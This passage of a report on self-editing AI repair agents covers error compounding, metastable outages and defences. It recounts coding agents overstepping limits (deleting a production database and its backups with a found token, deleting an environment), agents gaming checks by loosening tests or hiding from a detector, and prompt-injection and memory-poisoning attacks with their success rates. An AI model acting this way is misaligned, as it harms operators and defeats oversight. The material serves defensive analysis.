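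However, none of the experiments tested a repair loop. The agents solved programming problems and didn't edit other agents, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. The test was also faulty, so the agents could pass it only by cheating. A repair agent can usually pass its tests by fixing the fault, so it may copy cheats less often.

### Do errors compound?

A common worry about self-editing agents is that their errors will build up faster than anyone can remove them. The argument has three premises:

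1. An error that gets past the checks persists.
2. Later versions inherit it.
3. Some errors weaken the checks on later changes.

If all three hold, each round begins with more errors and a smaller chance of catching new ones. In the fault-breeding model, the share of faults anyone notices therefore falls over time.

Pan and colleagues' maintenance experiment is good evidence that errors persist when nobody asks for them to be fixed. A loop that tracks its own results may do better. One hyperagent recorded that an edit had raised its acceptance rate for papers to 94% and lowered its accuracy to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier. It then rewrote the prompt to correct this.

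Whether a new version inherits a flaw depends on how the system chooses the version it builds on. An archive lets new versions branch from one that predates the mistake, and Vaid's results suggest that bad behaviour passes only weakly through written notes. Neither protection is complete. The variant that removed the markers had a perfect score, so a rule that favours high scores would have made it more likely to be chosen as a starting point.

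That variant is also the clearest evidence that an error can weaken later checks, since any descendant that inherited its logging code would have escaped the detector too. ChatAssert similarly loosened a failing test until the test passed. The main objection is that engineers can prevent this by keeping the tests and the evidence outside the agent's control. Using a model as a judge can also help. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on programming tasks, found that such a judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, while hidden tests added little.

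The strongest reply to the compounding argument is that improvements persist and pass to later versions too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of proposed edits help and 70% do equal harm. A good test accepts 90% of the helpful edits and 10% of the harmful ones. On average, each proposal then improves the agent by

0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.20

where 1 is the effect of one helpful edit. The agent gets steadily better even though most proposals are bad. If the test weakens and accepts half of the harmful edits, the result is 0.27 − 0.35 = −0.08, and the agent gets steadily worse. Half is a realistic figure, since the Claude models that reviewed Django patches accepted about that share of the wrong ones.

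The gains of the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents show that selection can accumulate improvements over many rounds. The evidence that errors compound is less direct, because none of these experiments tracked an error through all three steps of a repair loop.

Both processes can also happen in the same agent. The workflow search in the misevolution study selected for coding performance, and refusals of harmful requests fell because the search didn't measure them. A maintainer of a self-editing repair agent should therefore test each new version on more than repairs, for example with a fixed set of cases in which the right action is to leave a test alone, report that a task is impossible or ask a person.

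## Colliding automation and attacks on the repair agent

A repair agent can also do harm without changing itself. Its repairs may interfere with other automated systems and worsen an incident, or an attacker may trick it into making a harmful change.

### Failures that outlast their cause

A *metastable failure* continues after its trigger has gone, because the system's own reactions sustain it. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* to explain outages that seem unpredictable beforehand and obvious afterwards.

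The best-known kind is the retry storm. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A second program resends any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. A surge in demand delays the answers, the resent requests pile up, and the server wastes time on requests it has already answered. If the surge lasts long enough, the backlog keeps growing even after demand returns to 30.

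Resending a lost request and working through a queue are both sensible reactions, but together they can form a cycle in which each part's stabilising response disturbs the next. Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace metastable failures to such cycles. They can also cause symptoms other than overload, as on a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

Such failures were common before anyone used AI agents for repair. *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, attributes to them at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade.

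### Two repair agents that undo each other's work

In this invented example, two repair agents maintain the invoice agent. One looks for missing reports and the other for long waiting times. A run takes 20 minutes. Deploying a change restarts the invoice agent, and the unfinished run goes back to the queue without a report.

1. The file server fails for ten minutes, and a run ends without a report.
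2. The report agent adds a completion check. The restart interrupts the next run.
3. The queue is now longer, so the speed agent removes the check to save time. This restart interrupts another run.
4. The report agent finds more runs without reports and adds the check again.

The file server is working again by now, but the loop continues without the outage. If the two agents take turns every 15 minutes, no 20-minute run finishes. The queue keeps growing and reports keep going missing, so both agents have a reason to continue. Each change could pass its own tests, so testing individual repairs more thoroughly wouldn't end the loop.

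A compulsory pause would solve this. If neither repair agent could deploy anything for an hour after the last change, three runs would finish in that hour. As long as fewer than three new requests arrive per hour, the queue shrinks until neither agent has a reason to act. Farahbakhsh and colleagues likewise recommend postponing disruptive actions until the system has settled. A simpler remedy here is to let the current run finish before each restart.

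### Two outages in which engineers switched off automation

The following two outages are useful evidence even though language-model agents did not cause them, because conventional repair systems have run at large scale for much longer than such agents have.

The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 began in the system that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service. One program writes plans that list the servers behind the address, and three independent copies of another program, called Enactors, apply them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened:

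1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete outdated ones.
3. The first Enactor finally applied its plan, which was old by now, over the newer one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every server from the address.

The automation couldn't repair the empty record, because the deletion had left it in a state that blocked further updates. Engineers corrected the record by hand and had restored the address by 2:25 a.m.

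The outage continued, however. AWS keeps a temporary lease on each physical server that hosts its customers' virtual machines, and many leases had expired. The system that renews them had so many to renew that new leases timed out before it finished, which created more work. This fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the failure continued after its original trigger had gone. Engineers ended it by limiting incoming work and restarting machines.

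Later that morning, health checks began to fail on healthy load balancers because new machines didn't yet have their network settings. An automatic system responded by taking capacity out of service. Engineers switched that system off at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy capacity back.

Meta's outage began in December 2024 with a configuration change that caused routing errors in every region. Mitra (2026) writes in *Teaching AI to Fight Fires*, a companion to an @Scale conference talk, that a rollback couldn't restore a clean state because the routing was already inconsistent. Engineers stopped deployments and disabled self-healing systems "to prevent further damage". Mitra doesn't report that those systems had already made the outage worse, so this was a precaution. Recovery required switching the power off and on in data centres, then several more days of work.

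Mitra believes an AI agent could have reduced the outage to a 15-minute investigation and a targeted rollback. Early detection might well have helped. But Meta's own investigation agent gets the root cause right on its first attempt only about 40% of the time, so an agent that acted on every first guess would often have changed the wrong thing.

### When an agent's repair did the damage

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent was doing a routine task when it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it itself. It found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to run a deletion command, which required no confirmation and erased the database and its backups in nine seconds. IBTimes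 UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

This account comes from the company's founder. The agent produced a written "confession", but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The unrestricted token and the missing confirmation step are easier to establish, and each was worth fixing regardless of the agent's reasoning.

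An earlier case, from December 2025, became public in February 2026. AWS engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro resolve a problem without supervision, and it chose to delete and recreate the whole environment. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports a 13-hour interruption, citing four people familiar with the matter. Amazon disputes this interpretation and blames misconfigured access controls in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'*. It also says the event affected one service in one region of mainland China. The two explanations are compatible, since the agent chose a drastic repair and its permissions allowed it.

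Neither agent was repairing another agent. The outages at US banks and government agencies in November 2026 are even weaker evidence, because people applied the changes. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked some of the outages to rushed patches for security flaws that AI had found. But IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* notes that the National Security Agency described its own disruption as a problem during routine maintenance and didn't attribute it to AI.

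Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts worse incidents than these. Agents that handle most incidents well will eventually face one they can't solve, and their failed repairs will add to the problem. People will then have to understand both the original problem and the agents' changes, possibly while the agents are still making more. In the AWS and Meta cases, engineers could at least switch off the automation, and they knew how it behaved.

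### Deceiving a repair agent

A trace contains whatever the maintained agent has read, including users' messages and web pages. A supplier might send an invoice with a hidden note that looks like official advice for fixing an error. The invoice agent ignores the note but copies it into its trace. The repair agent, which may have permission to change code, then reads the trace looking for this kind of advice. Security researchers call this attack *indirect prompt injection*, because the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads instead of giving them to the agent directly.

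In April 2026, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether agents that debug cloud services would follow instructions planted in logs and error reports. The test system intercepted every command before it could run. Each model faced each of the 32 attacks five times.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Same, when told not to carry out fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
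| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Newer models may resist attacks better, but a model that doesn't issue the exact planted command can still be unsafe. Sonnet 4.6 issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the trials with harmless logs, so the planted text still influenced it. Microsoft's commercial filter caught 1 of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text when it appeared outside a log.

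*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which false monitoring data led operations agents to damage their own systems. Using the data's expected structure to remove suspicious text before the agents read it blocked those attacks without harming normal performance. This should be harder with traces, because the evidence a repair agent needs is often free text from users.

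An attacker can also submit a false bug report. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 150 real issues in ordinary software and added requests that sounded like routine maintenance but would create a security hole. A repair agent, tested with three different models, produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the hole in 48.5–54.0% of cases. The tests couldn't reveal the attack because the agent had also fixed the real bug.

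These rates may be somewhat high for a first attempt, since the researchers kept only reports that had already misled another agent. But a patient attacker could select reports in the same way. Detection was also poor. Models given the report, the patch and a code scanner's results classified 65.9% of cases correctly on average, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified 75.8% correctly. A repair agent that prioritizes complaints, as LangSmith Engine does, might read a false report sooner than an honest one.

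If an attacker deceives a repair agent once, a shared store of past fixes, such as the one in AgentDebugX, could spread the bad fix to later repairs. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that poisons an agent's store of successful experiences. In later runs, the agent retrieves experiences from similar tasks and imitates them. In a repair system, the poisoned entry might be a fix that seems to work but quietly removes a security check.

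*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such influence lasts. The researchers planted one instruction in something the agent read during its first task, then gave it further tasks without interfering again. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. After the researchers refined the wording for each system, the agent did what the attacker wanted on 9–46% of later tasks, depending on the system. Deleting the original entry might not end the attack, because the agent sometimes wrote the instruction into new memories.

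The influence was much weaker when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. In longer runs with mixed tasks, it then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with one of the memory systems. A large store of legitimate fixes may therefore offer some protection, but it also exposes more agents to a poisoned entry. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a shared store could affect many agents at once, though it found no destructive outbreak of this kind in the sources it reviewed.

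### What each defence stops, and what it costs

A maintainer can limit the damage without first working out whether the repair agent is mistaken or deceived.

| Defence | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only diagnosis | Direct damage by the repair agent | A person has to make every repair |
| Narrow permissions | Changes outside the assigned area | Some repairs need access that the agent lacks |
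| Limit on attempts | Endless retries | The agent may give up just before it would have succeeded |
| Limit on simultaneous changes | Repairs that overwrite or disturb one another | Urgent repairs may have to wait |
| Staged release | A bad change reaching every user at once | Most users keep the old fault for longer |
| Automatic undo | A detected bad change staying live | The old fault returns, and outside effects remain |
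| Stop switch | Further harm from any automated repair | People have to handle every fault themselves |

**Read-only diagnosis** can still save a lot of time. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro's own service, where 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. In one case it delivered a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and an engineer decided what to do. The tools themselves have to enforce the read-only limit, since Llama still issued planted commands after being told not to carry out fixes. The limit also doesn't protect the engineer from a false diagnosis. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which tested the older GPT-4o mini on security logs, planted text distorted summaries more easily than classifications or recommended fixes.

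Narrow permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because an agent can correct a credential without the power to delete a database. They protect less against a false bug report, which can lead the agent to make a harmful edit in a file it is supposed to change. Someone also has to update the permissions as the maintained agent grows.

Limits on attempts don't rule out a metastable failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that a retry storm can persist even when each request has a finite number of retries, because new requests bring new retries. Making each wait between retries longer than the last gives the system time to recover but slows repairs.

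Limits on simultaneous changes should include a check at the moment each change is written. The delayed AWS Enactor checked its plan only at the start, and the result was out of date by the time it applied the plan. A repair system can require each change to name the version it was based on and reject the change if that version is no longer current. This wouldn't stop the two agents in the invoice example, which always start from the current version, so they need the pause as well. After its outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

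**Staged release** sends a new version to a small share of users first. It matters more as agents deploy more changes. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites a June report from the hosting company Vercel that coding agents start more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, although many of these are only previews. A small first stage can miss rare faults, just as a few clean test runs can. A hidden weakness that has no effect until an attacker exploits it will probably pass every stage.

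**Automatic undo** works best for files, settings and databases with saved copies. It can't reverse a bank transfer or other actions outside the company's control, as an executive at the data-security company Rubrik warns in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). The saved copies must also be out of the agent's reach, unlike PocketOS's backups. An undo is itself an automatic change, so it should count towards the limits. Otherwise, it could become part of a loop like the one between the report agent and the speed agent.

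**A stop switch** protects against failures that nobody foresaw, which is why engineers at both AWS and Meta resorted to one. It should cut off the repair agents' access directly, because an agent may ignore an instruction to stop. Using the switch can carry considerable risk, because any real failure then needs a person's attention. AWS left automatic failover off for about four and a half hours. A team that rarely repairs anything by hand should practise working with the agents turned off. The switch also has to cancel changes that have been issued but not yet applied, since the plan that brought down DynamoDB's address was an old one that arrived late.
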